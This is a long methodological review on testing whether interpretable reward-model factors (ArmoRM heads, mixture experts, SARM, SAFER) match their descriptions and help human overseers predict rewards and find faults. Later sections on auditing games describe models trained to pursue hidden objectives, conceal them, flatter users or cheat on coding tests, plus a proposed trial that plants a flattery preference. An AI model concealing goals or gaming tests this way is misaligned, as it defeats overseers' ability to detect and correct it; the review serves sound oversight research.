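Such failures happen in practice. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) compared people's scores on a personality test written by a language model with their scores on an established questionnaire. The correlations between matching traits averaged 0.53, but the correlation for compliance was only 0.36. The new test's compliance score correlated more strongly with the questionnaire's scores for gregariousness and openness to ideas than with its score for compliance.

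Disagreement between raters limits how high these correlations can go. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each answer for the same five qualities as in the original HelpSteer dataset. In the final data, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. If we treat these figures as correlations between raters, a head that measured coherence perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at only about $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$, and the limit for helpfulness would be about 0.89. Testers should compare each head with its own limit, or raise the limit by averaging several people's ratings.

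The true limits may be even lower. Agreement on coherence was only 0.17 at first. It rose after the team clarified its guidelines, but partly because the team also discarded about half of all annotations, many from people who disagreed with the others.

### Why ratings of different qualities rise together

A head can't learn to distinguish two qualities if its training ratings don't. Five of ArmoRM's heads learned from HelpSteer, where ratings of correctness closely follow ratings of helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, they follow them even more closely:

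| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings is higher than the agreement between different people rating correctness. Two annotators agreed on correctness at 0.79, so the averages of two separate groups of three would correlate at about 0.92. The same people's helpfulness ratings therefore predict an answer's correctness rating at least as well as other people's correctness ratings would, so helpfulness and correctness are hardly separate measures by Campbell and Fiske's standards.

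An innocent explanation is that false answers are rarely helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all its answers are coherent. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) likewise assumes that better answers tend to score higher on several qualities.

The other explanation is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". In HelpSteer, the same annotator gave each answer all five ratings, so someone who liked an answer overall may have rated it higher for correctness without checking the facts.

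A high correlation between ratings of different qualities doesn't show whether the qualities really go together or the raters show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the two using school essays that trained people had rated for several qualities. Each person's ratings of different qualities correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. After a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and rater severity, correlations of 0.36 to 0.59 remained. For AI judges, the median remaining correlation was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other. Much of the original correlation was therefore probably real, but people still showed more of a halo effect than most of the AI judges.

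AI judges have other problems separating qualities, which matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 supplied its ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked an AI judge to compare chatbots overall and on five criteria, including correctness, safety and style. The chatbots' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores, and most of the chatbots had nearly identical safety scores.

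In *Value Entanglement* (2026), people rated how moral and how grammatical a set of sentences was, and the two kinds of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). When the language model Gemma-2 9B rated the grammar of the sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.48 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.37 with their morality ratings. Its morality ratings correlated at 0.91 with people's morality ratings and at only 0.05 with their grammar ratings. Finding that one head of a reward model measures what its description says is therefore no evidence that another head does.

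Even the names of factors can get mixed up. *UltraFeedback* (2023) defines truthfulness as being faithful to facts and never making anything up. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) uses a definition of honesty based on whether the assistant admits what it doesn't know. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) took its prompts from UltraFeedback but prints these two definitions under each other's names. Swapping the names of two heads in a reward model in the same way would mislead its overseers without changing its accuracy.

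Testers can reduce the halo effect in their own ratings by having different people rate different qualities. If they use AI judges, they can ask about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does by default for this reason.

### The evidence on ArmoRM's heads

Wang and colleagues evaluated ArmoRM by its total reward, which scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. A model can reach this score even if its honesty head doesn't measure honesty. The researchers did correct one failure of discriminant validity, the high correlation of most heads with verbosity.

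The correction may not solve the problem for an overseer. It makes the correlation zero on UltraFeedback, but not necessarily on other data. A zero correlation overall can also hide opposite biases, such as favouring long answers to maths problems and short answers to casual questions. Some honest answers are longer because they explain what is uncertain, so subtracting verbosity could remove some of what the honesty head is supposed to measure. Testers should therefore compare each head's scores, before and after the correction, with honesty ratings and word count, separately for each type of prompt.

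ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads, one trained on people's ratings and one on GPT-4's, supply part of the table of correlations that Campbell and Fiske recommended. HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness could serve as a second pair, since ArmoRM's developers consider them quite similar. If the two helpfulness heads correlate less with each other than with the other heads from their own datasets, their outputs reflect who did the rating more than which quality was rated. A high correlation between the two would be weaker evidence that they measure the same quality, because all the heads take the same internal summary as input.

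*reward-lens*, the most detailed study of ArmoRM's internals, doesn't settle whether the names are right. Nadaf derived directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity from the model's internal activity. The cosines between pairs of these directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so every pair overlapped. Nadaf also measured the cosine between ArmoRM's reward direction and six concepts, including verbosity and confidence. None exceeded 0.08, compared with 0.34 for Skywork. The cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016, so 0.08 is small but probably not due to chance.

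Nadaf used the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads as its reward direction. This average leaves out the gating network and the verbosity correction, and it can't show whether any one head matches its name. Its cosine with verbosity was −0.05, even though ArmoRM's developers found that most heads correlate highly with verbosity. This may be because the numbers in the summary are correlated, so two directions can be nearly at right angles and still give answers similar scores. Testers should therefore correlate scores on real answers rather than compare directions. Nadaf's software can extract the heads one by one, so a proper test would mainly require new human ratings.

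### Changing one thing and counting the effects

Correlations can't rule out every alternative explanation, because testers can only adjust for qualities they have measured. They can learn more by changing one thing and observing the result. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid AI judge. Its verdict must change when a small edit alters the quality being judged, and must stay the same when an edit leaves that quality unchanged. Testers can check a head in the same way. Replacing "I'm not sure, but I think" with "It is certain that" in front of a guess should lower an answer's honesty score, while adding a paragraph of accurate background should not raise it.

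Testers need both kinds of edit, because a head that gave every answer the same score would pass the second test. Agreement with people's choices can't replace these tests. In the same study, a model that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of people's votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons.

Testers can also keep the answers fixed and change a factor's weight. They then count the wanted changes, where the reward model switches to the answer that is better by the factor's description, and the unwanted ones, where it switches away from that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model without its honesty factor prefers the more honest answer in 80 of 100 pairs. Adding the factor at a high weight corrects 9 of the 20 errors but creates 12 new ones among the other 80 pairs. The wanted rate is 45% and the unwanted rate is 15%, yet the model now makes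 23 errors instead of 20. Testers should therefore report the counts as well as the rates.

### Three steps for auditing mixture experts

The fullest set of such tests on reward factors is in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. Wang and colleagues audit experts in three steps, each meant to rule out a weaker explanation of the one before:

- **Coherence.** Do the prompts that the router sends to an expert have something in common?
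- **Correspondence.** Is the expert better than the others on those prompts, and does giving it more weight change preferences as expected?
- **Composability.** Can developers combine the experts in new proportions to match preferences that the model has not seen?

They compared their sparse mixture with a conventional mixture and with MiCRo, whose training favours equal routing weights. All three had the same architecture and training data, so differences between them must come from the training objective.

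For the first comparison, they used Reddit questions on four known subjects and gave each model five experts. They labelled each expert by its most common subject and measured its purity, the share of its 50 top test prompts that belong to that subject. Purity averaged 84.8% for the sparse mixture, 60.8% for the conventional one and 50.3% for MiCRo. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert labelled "academic" would have a purity of about 41% even if it received prompts at random.

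High purity is not enough. Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of training settings, and the highest purity, 92%, came from a model whose router sent almost everything to a single expert. That model's experts were only 1.35 points more accurate than average on their own subjects, compared with 5.77 points for the best combination.

Labels based on routing can also fail to show what an expert is good at. In one run of the sparse mixture, the expert labelled "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on fiction, but also on academic and professional questions. Wang and colleagues blame this mismatch for most of the 2 to 3 points of accuracy the model lost compared with the other mixtures. An overseer who read only the labels would not have known that this expert was the best for legal advice.

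They then trained models with 20 experts on a large, general preference dataset with no known subjects, and had a language model describe each expert. Fidelity here measures how closely a judge's decisions match the prompts' routing weights. Specialisation is an expert's accuracy on the 10% of prompts routed to it most strongly, minus the average accuracy of all experts on the same prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Specialisation |
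|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.13 |
| Conventional mixture | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| MiCRo | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 | −9.06 |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.48 |
| Random baseline | – | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The three mixtures are within about a point of one another in accuracy, but their fidelity ranges from 0.15 to 0.38.

The conventional mixture's descriptions fit its routing fairly well, with a fidelity of 0.29, but its experts are no better on their own prompts than on prompts routed to other experts. A description like "asks for computer code" could be true of the prompts an expert receives but irrelevant to how it scores answers, because the other experts would score them just as well.

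The comparison with WIMHF and SARM is less reliable. Measures designed for experts with their own prompts may not suit WIMHF, whose features describe differences between answers. The fidelity figures also can't be compared with the 0.33 that Movva and colleagues measured for WIMHF on other data, because they come from samples in which half the prompts were in the top tenth by factor score.

### Good descriptions of experts that do little

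Across the sparse mixture's 20 experts, the published figures for fidelity and specialisation have a correlation of −0.19, so a good description doesn't appear to be a sign of a specialised expert. With so few experts, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

Expert 11 is an extreme case. Its description is about technical advice in software engineering, but its fidelity is −0.19, so prompts that fit the description tend to get slightly lower routing weights than others. The expert is still 19.49 points more accurate than average on the prompts it receives, so it has a real speciality that the description doesn't capture.

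The nine experts with a specialisation below 9 points cover only three subjects: general advice and information, harmful requests, and questions with false premises. The other eleven all have a specialisation above 15 points. The router apparently divides each of the three subjects among several experts that do much the same job. An overseer who read the descriptions of three experts for harmful requests might assume they apply three different standards, when they may be duplicates.

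Adding experts made this conflict clearer. Wang and colleagues trained the sparse mixture with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 experts. Fidelity rose up to 30 experts and then levelled off, while specialisation fell throughout. More experts let the router sort prompts into narrower groups, which are easier to describe, but each expert then has fewer examples to learn from. A developer who chose the number of experts by fidelity alone would pick 30 or more and get experts that differ less in what they do. Wang and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so the exact point where fidelity levelled off may be due to chance.

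Whether the experts specialise may depend on the data. In their follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues trained the sparse mixture with 20 experts on Reddit data. Its fidelity was higher there than on the general dataset. But on their top prompts, its experts were only 0.07 points more accurate than the other experts, and their accuracy was 52%, barely above chance.

The follow-up also removed each expert in turn and counted how many preferences changed among that expert's top examples. When routing weights were used to choose the examples, removal changed 0.64% of preferences on the general dataset and 2.18% on Reddit. Training the model for contribution contrast and choosing the examples by that contrast raised the figures to 1.29% and 7.23%. This method also produced expert descriptions with higher fidelity, and five annotators preferred them to those from the other methods.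 But even with this method, the expert an overseer reads about usually does not decide the outcome alone.

### Raising an expert's weight

To test causally whether a factor matches its description, Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion, such as clarity or creativity. They trained mixtures of ten experts with the criterion in the prompt, then removed it for the test. For each of 17 criteria, they picked the expert whose top prompts had most often contained that criterion, and set that expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

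They compared the model's choices with and without that expert. The desired flip rate is the share of the errors made without the expert that adding it corrects, and the undesired flip rate is the share of correct choices that adding it turns into errors. The sparse mixture's desired flip rate averaged 4.2 points higher than the strongest baseline's. It rose with the expert's weight and passed 60% at a weight of 1, while the undesired flip rate stayed low.

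The 60% would mean little without the undesired rate. At a weight of 1, the chosen expert alone determines the reward model's preferences, so an expert that picked answers at random would correct half of the errors and reverse half of the correct choices. Wang and colleagues also raised the weights of randomly chosen experts, which changed many preferences too. The experts chosen for their prompts did better, and this difference is the evidence that routing reveals something about an expert's preferences.

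In the last step, they froze the experts in the mixtures trained on the general dataset and let the router learn new weights from 50 examples of a single criterion. The sparse mixture's accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with gains of 15.3 points for SARM, 9.6 for the conventional mixture and 9.4 for MiCRo. When the mixtures were trained on LMArena data instead, the sparse one still gained the most, but its final accuracy was almost the same as the conventional one's (79.2% against 78.7%).

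ArmoRM gained only 0.6 points, although the criteria included factual accuracy and user-friendliness, which sound close to some of its heads. If its heads mostly rise and fall together, as the halo effect in the ratings would suggest, changing their weights can't change many preferences. The small gain is only a hint that they do, because the method of adjusting the weights may also have been a poor fit for ArmoRM.

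An expert can be useful even if its description is uninformative. After training on examples of innovativeness, the expert whose weight the router raised most was described as "asks a question containing a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise". Wang and colleagues call such matches plausible, but few overseers would have predicted this one.

### Changing safety features in SARM and SAFER

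To test SARM, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in another dataset. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. The researchers take this as evidence that the feature is causally controllable.

The result follows partly from SARM's formula. Multiplying the weight $w_i$ by $c$ changes the reward by

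$$\Delta r = (c - 1)\, w_i z_i$$

so every answer with a positive factor score $z_i$ must move, and every answer with a score of zero must stay put. The experiment therefore measures which answers activate the feature, and the same information was available from the factor scores before anyone changed the weight. It still confirms that the feature is selective on new data. But Zhang and colleagues put the rejected answers to safety questions in the same group as all the unrelated answers, where a rise in their scores would be hard to see. They also report shifts in scores rather than the number of preferences that changed.

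*SAFER* describes a stronger intervention, since it changes the training data and retrains the reward model. It found 32 safety-related features in a reward model and used them to rank preference pairs. Altering the labels of a small share of the highest-ranked pairs lowered the new model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Choosing the pairs by the size of the difference in reward instead lowered safety to 77.7 and chat to 57.5. Random changes had little effect on safety.

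The features also helped improve the data. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest raised the safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for removing random pairs. A larger reward model gave similar results in both experiments.

This is good evidence that the 32 features together relate to safety and not just to general quality. It is much weaker evidence for any one description, because the ranking adds up all the features. If five of the 32 descriptions were wrong, the scores might hardly change.

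### Whether a successful intervention proves the description

Interventions like these can show that a factor matters and where it matters, but not that its description is right, because several descriptions may predict the same result. For example, raising the weight of a factor described as "declines unsafe requests" would favour refusals even if the factor tracked apologies, short answers or a formal tone, as long as the refusals in the test had that feature too.

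To decide between two descriptions, testers need answers in which they disagree. Suppose that testers suspect that an honesty head really tracks length. They write four versions of each answer and average the head's output over many prompts, with these invented results:

| | 80 words | 240 words |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it is unsure | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Claims to be certain | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Admitting uncertainty raises the score by 0.04, and tripling the length raises it by 0.19. Testers who had compared only the long answers that admitted uncertainty with the short, overconfident ones would have found a difference of 0.23 and concluded that the head did what its description says.

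The edits need checking too, because a language model asked to make an answer more honest may also make it longer, politer or vaguer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* had people confirm the direction of each change, with a level of agreement set in advance. It also used separate families of models to write, verify and judge the edits. Testers of reward factors could show people both versions of an answer without the factor's description and ask what differs. If people mention tone before honesty, the edit needs rewriting.

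It also helps to record how each edit changes the scores of the other factors. If an edit meant to change honesty moves the helpfulness and safety scores as much as the honesty score, the edit may have changed the general quality of the answer, or the factors may not measure different things. The same edit's effect on factors with unrelated descriptions gives a baseline for how much scores move by chance.

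Removing an expert may change almost no preferences, even if its description is accurate, because three others have learned the same thing. Together, the four could still determine how the reward model scores every reply to a dangerous request. Testers should therefore also remove groups of factors with similar descriptions before concluding that a factor does nothing.

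## Testing whether overseers can predict rewards and find faults

An accurately described factor may still be of little use to an overseer who has to consider dozens at once. To find out whether the whole set helps people, testers can have them predict the reward model's choices or look for faults in the model. In both cases, a comparison group has to do the same task without the factors.

### Setting up a prediction test

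Participants first study a few dozen pairs of answers that the reward model has scored. One group sees how much each factor contributed to the difference between the two scores, and the comparison group sees only the total scores. Everyone then reads new pairs and predicts which answer the reward model will score higher.

For one pair of answers, the group with factors might see the following invented numbers. Each contribution is the factor's weight times the difference between the two answers' scores on that factor.

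| Factor | Contribution to answer A's lead |
|---|---|
| "Explains step by step" | +0.9 |
| "Praises the user" | +0.6 |
| "Gives specific detail" | −0.8 |
| All other factors | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.8 |

Participants must not see the factor scores of the new answers. If they did, they could add up the contributions and get every prediction right without understanding the descriptions.

They also need to know that they should predict the reward model's choice even when they disagree with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave its participants an explicit instruction of this kind before they used a language model's explanations to predict its answers to new questions. Without it, many people will simply pick the better answer, which is usually right and can hide what the factors add. Suppose that the reward model and people prefer the same answer in 80%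 of ordinary pairs, and that the two groups get these invented results:

| Share of correct predictions | Total scores | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the reward model prefers the better answer | 90% | 85% |
| Pairs where it prefers the worse answer | 25% | 45% |
| Ordinary mixture of the two (80 to 20) | 77% | 77% |

On a random sample of pairs, people with and without the factors would both predict the reward model's choice correctly 77% of the time. But people with the factors correctly predict almost twice as many of the choices that an overseer would object to. Testers should therefore include many pairs in which the reward model scores the worse answer higher, and report results for those pairs separately from the rest.

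In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor answers first without an explanation and then with one. A test with this design needs fewer people because it compares each participant with themselves. However, people may do better the second time just because they have thought about the question for longer, so some participants should get a second attempt without seeing any factors.

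### Reward bars in games

Most experiments that show people a decomposed reward involve agents that play simple games. The designers define several types of reward, such as points for damaging enemies and penalties for damaging friends, and the agent learns a separate forecast for each type:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the agent's forecast of future reward of type $c$ if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent takes the action with the highest total across types. A bar chart of the separate forecasts, known as reward bars, resembles the table of contributions above. The names of the bars are more trustworthy than most factor descriptions, because the designers defined each type of reward before training.

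*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. In a simple war game, the agent attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's forecasts), both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

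People who saw reward bars wrote better descriptions than people who did not ($p = 0.012$). The effect of saliency maps was weaker ($p = 0.086$). But the bars did not consistently improve predictions, and no group got better at predicting over the session. When the agent made a surprising choice, every group could do worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. At three other decisions, people with neither explanation predicted best and people with both predicted worst, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. Someone who can describe a reward well after the test may therefore still be bad at predicting its effects.

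The bars may have been more useful for finding a fault. The agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when attacking enemies. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. The fault was hard to see in its behaviour, because the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no other option. All eight participants who pointed out the fault had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250.

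That figure overstates the evidence, because Anderson and colleagues looked for 18 ideas in the descriptions and highlighted this one as a particularly interesting difference between groups. More than 50 other people saw the bars and did not mention the fault, although nobody asked them to look for one. Still, this is the clearest case in these experiments of people using a decomposed reward to find something they would have missed in the total.

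Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had people identify agents' priorities, such as whether a simulated car put speed above driving in the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people judged agents that drove on a highway and 159 judged agents that played Pacman. Some participants saw reward bars and others saw short videos. The researchers also varied whether the scenes showed typical moments or those when the agent's choice mattered most.

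Reward bars improved accuracy in both games. Choosing important moments helped people without bars in Pacman, but it added nothing overall for people with bars. Participants' confidence and satisfaction hardly reflected these differences, so testers can't use either as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well, since the tallest bar often showed the answer. The task was harder when two priorities were close, as with a driving agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw bars for typical moments identified this agent's priorities 44% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw bars for important moments and 18% for those who saw videos of typical moments.

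The Pacman agents also show why participants need to see contributions as well as weights. One agent gave equal weight to every type of reward but concentrated on ordinary pills, which were worth the least, because the maze contained so many of them. In a reward model, a factor with a small weight can have a large effect if its score often differs between answers.

### Measuring how well people understand a reward

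Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah studied the same problem in robots, whose operators may need to know what reward function they have learned. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they proposed four measures of how well people understand a reward function. One of them, preference elicitation, is similar to the prediction test.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, validated four measures of this kind in an experiment and found that they reflected two underlying components. Feature alignment is how closely a person's idea of the features and their weights matches the agent's. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person would choose matches the agent's. Because these are separate, a participant might memorise every factor weight and still be unable to predict which answer will get the higher reward. A quiz about the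 weights therefore can't replace a prediction test, although it is easier to run.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that when a reward had more features, people understood it less well and had to work harder. Telling people the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. Abstraction, which summarises the reward in broader terms, was the next best approach and reduced workload when the reward was complex.

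For a model with 1,024 factors, testers could show only the five largest contributions and a single figure for the rest, or combine related factors into themes. Each version is a different explanation and needs its own test. If testers group "praises the user" under a theme called "friendly tone", for example, an overseer may not notice that the model rewards flattery.

Experience with reward functions may not help overseers much. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a study aimed at practitioners of reinforcement learning, had people choose between reward functions. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than chance at choosing those that would improve an agent's behaviour, although three people made no mistakes. Most participants did better when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with human preferences. Overseers of a reward model may likewise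 learn more from a simple measure of its errors than from a list of its factors, so such a measure is worth including as another comparison.

### Misplaced trust in clear models

In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's coefficients were worse at correcting its largest mistake. The experiments give only weak evidence that this happened because a clear model inspires too much trust. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their own estimates followed the model no more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with typical US prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant, but people who saw the coefficients were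 again worse at correcting the mistake.

The experiment with the note about the odd layout suggested that distraction is a better explanation. If so, a tester can't detect the problem by asking overseers how much they trust the reward model.

The experiments also included people who had no model. They estimated the prices of ordinary apartments less accurately than people with a model did. People with a model would have done even better by copying its predictions. But the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms was much too high, and people without a model estimated that price best. Among people with a model, those who saw its coefficients did worse on this apartment than those who saw only its predictions. If reward factors had the same effect, they would help overseers with ordinary answers and mislead them about unusual ones, where a reward model is most likely to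 be wrong.

Some of this may transfer to reward models. Most decompositions add up features multiplied by weights, as the apartment model did, and a list of reward factors is usually longer than that model's two or eight features. The apartment model made its mistake because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and its coefficients couldn't show people what it left out. Similarly, factors can reveal that a reward model favours flattery, but they are less likely to reveal that it never checks facts.

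On the other hand, the participants' job was to estimate prices, while an overseer reviewing a reward model looks for mistakes from the start. A factor's description can also name the fault. An overseer who sees a large positive weight on "praises the user" has reason to suspect a problem, but the coefficient for bathrooms gave participants no information about odd layouts. The evidence on mistakes also comes from only two unusual apartments, and only the stranger one showed a significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

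These experiments mean that a trial should include faults that no factor describes, but they don't show that reward factors will make overseers worse at finding faults.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in an AI system and other people try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective.

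Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic avoided both problems in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* by having AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%.

Both interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. An auditor who has both may get an idea from one and confirm it with the other, so a win with both is weak evidence of what either would achieve alone.

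AuditBench better isolates what interpretability tools contribute, because none of its tools searches the training data. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

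With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second language model write varied openings for the target to continue. Five tools gave the agent information about the target's internal activity or changed that activity. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had milder training against confessions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessions, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the tool closest to reward factors, gave little benefit on any type of model.

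The autoencoder features did help in a few cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent discovered the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that did not look inside the model. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of the features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without making the auditor more successful.

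People may well do better with the same evidence, since Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes struggled in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. A stronger AI agent might also make better use of the tools. The gap is still a good reason to test overseers on complete reviews, because a factor that clearly points to a fault is useless if nobody follows it up.

To separate the value of factors from that of data, testers could vary both. In this invented example, auditors look for a fault in a reward model:

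| Share of auditors who find the fault | No access to the preference data | Access to the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Without factors | 30% | 70% |
| With factors | 40% | 72% |

Factors add 10 points for auditors who can't search the data, but only 2 for those who can. The smaller gain would apply to the developer's own staff, who usually have the data, and the larger gain to an outside auditor who receives only the reward model.

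### The missing experiment on language-model rewards

No study published up to late 2026 appears to have given people the factors of a language-model reward and tested whether this helped them predict its choices or find its faults. The closest tests have used descriptions of objectives. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 crowdworkers read an objective's description, a rubric and some examples, then scored chatbot answers against the objective. Over 400 judgements, their scores correlated at 0.497 with a language model's. This is moderate evidence that people and the language model interpreted the objectives similarly, but the crowdworkers did not have to predict preferences or find faults.

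Other work does not test human overseers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, and tells it to consider shortcuts such as unnecessary length or validation of the user. Language models then judge whether these explanations predict the reward model's preferences. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) presents its method as "a kind of alignment debugger tool" and reports that inspecting a tree can reveal a misaligned reward before anyone trains an agent on it. However, the method's developers inspected the trees themselves, and people who build a method know better than most overseers where to look for faults.

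### Planting a preference for flattery

A trial with a planted fault could fill this gap. Rewarding flattery is a suitable fault because a reward model could plausibly learn it from people who like compliments, and anyone can recognise flattery.

1. Add a compliment to one answer in each of several thousand preference pairs. For the faulty reward model, always add it to the rejected answer and then label that answer as preferred. For a clean model, add it to either answer at random and keep the original labels, so that compliments don't predict which answer wins.
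2. Check both models on new answers. Adding a compliment should raise the faulty model's scores and hardly change the clean model's. Their accuracy on pairs without compliments should be about the same.
3. Decompose both models and write the descriptions by the same procedure. Record whether any factor responds to compliments, but don't correct its description by hand.
4. Assign 180 people at random to three groups of 60. One group sees total scores, another sees the factors as well, and the last sees the same factors with their descriptions shuffled.
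5. Have each person review both models, in random order, knowing only that each may or may not have a fault. For each model, they name at most three faults that they would report before approving it.
6. Have judges who don't know the group or the model decide whether each report names flattery.

The check in step 2 matters because planting a fault can cause other damage. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. Many had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. The three retrained 80 of these models by another method, which restored some of their general abilities. One interpretability tool became better at revealing the hidden rule, and its improvement was greatest in the models that had recovered most. In the flattery trial, a badly damaged reward model could make the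 factors look better or worse than they are.

The shuffled descriptions control for the effects of having more to look at. People who see factors may spend longer on each answer or feel they ought to find something. If the group with correct descriptions does no better than the group with shuffled ones, the descriptions did not help.

Shuffling leaves the phrase "praises the user" on the screen, attached to the wrong factor, so some people will report flattery without any real evidence. The clean model helps to expose this, because they may report flattery there too if its list of factors contains the same phrase. Testers can also have everyone predict the reward model's choice for a few new pairs that differ only by a compliment. A person who has found the fault should expect the faulty model to choose the response with the compliment, and the compliment to make little difference in the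 clean model.

The limit of three reports prevents participants from listing every fault they can think of. AuditBench did not penalize wrong guesses, so an agent could have scored well by naming ten common vices.

A pilot study helps testers set the difficulty. Flattery was among the easiest behaviours to find in AuditBench, because the models flattered users in ordinary conversation. If most winning answers in the trial open with a compliment, nearly everyone will notice, with or without the factors. Testers could reduce the number of compliments in the study pairs until about half the group given total scores finds the fault.

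Participants should also rate their trust, satisfaction and workload, but testers need to keep these ratings separate from the results on fault detection. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) did this in a trial of 70 people, with one hypothesis about whether explanations help people recognise the causes of an agent's failures and three about satisfaction, trust and workload.

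The best participants would be people who review reward models for a living, but Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. Testers could start with crowdworkers and repeat the trial with as many specialists as they can find. If each person takes 90 minutes and earns $15 an hour, paying 180 people would cost about $4,000.

### Interpreting the results

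Suppose the trial gives these invented results:

| Group | Reported flattery in the faulty model | Reported flattery in the clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total scores | 27 of 60 (45%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 35 points |
| Factors | 42 of 60 (70%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 55 points |
| Shuffled descriptions | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 30 points |

Factors raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points over total scores. The 95% confidence interval is

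$$0.70 - 0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{60} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{60}} = 0.25 \pm 0.17$$

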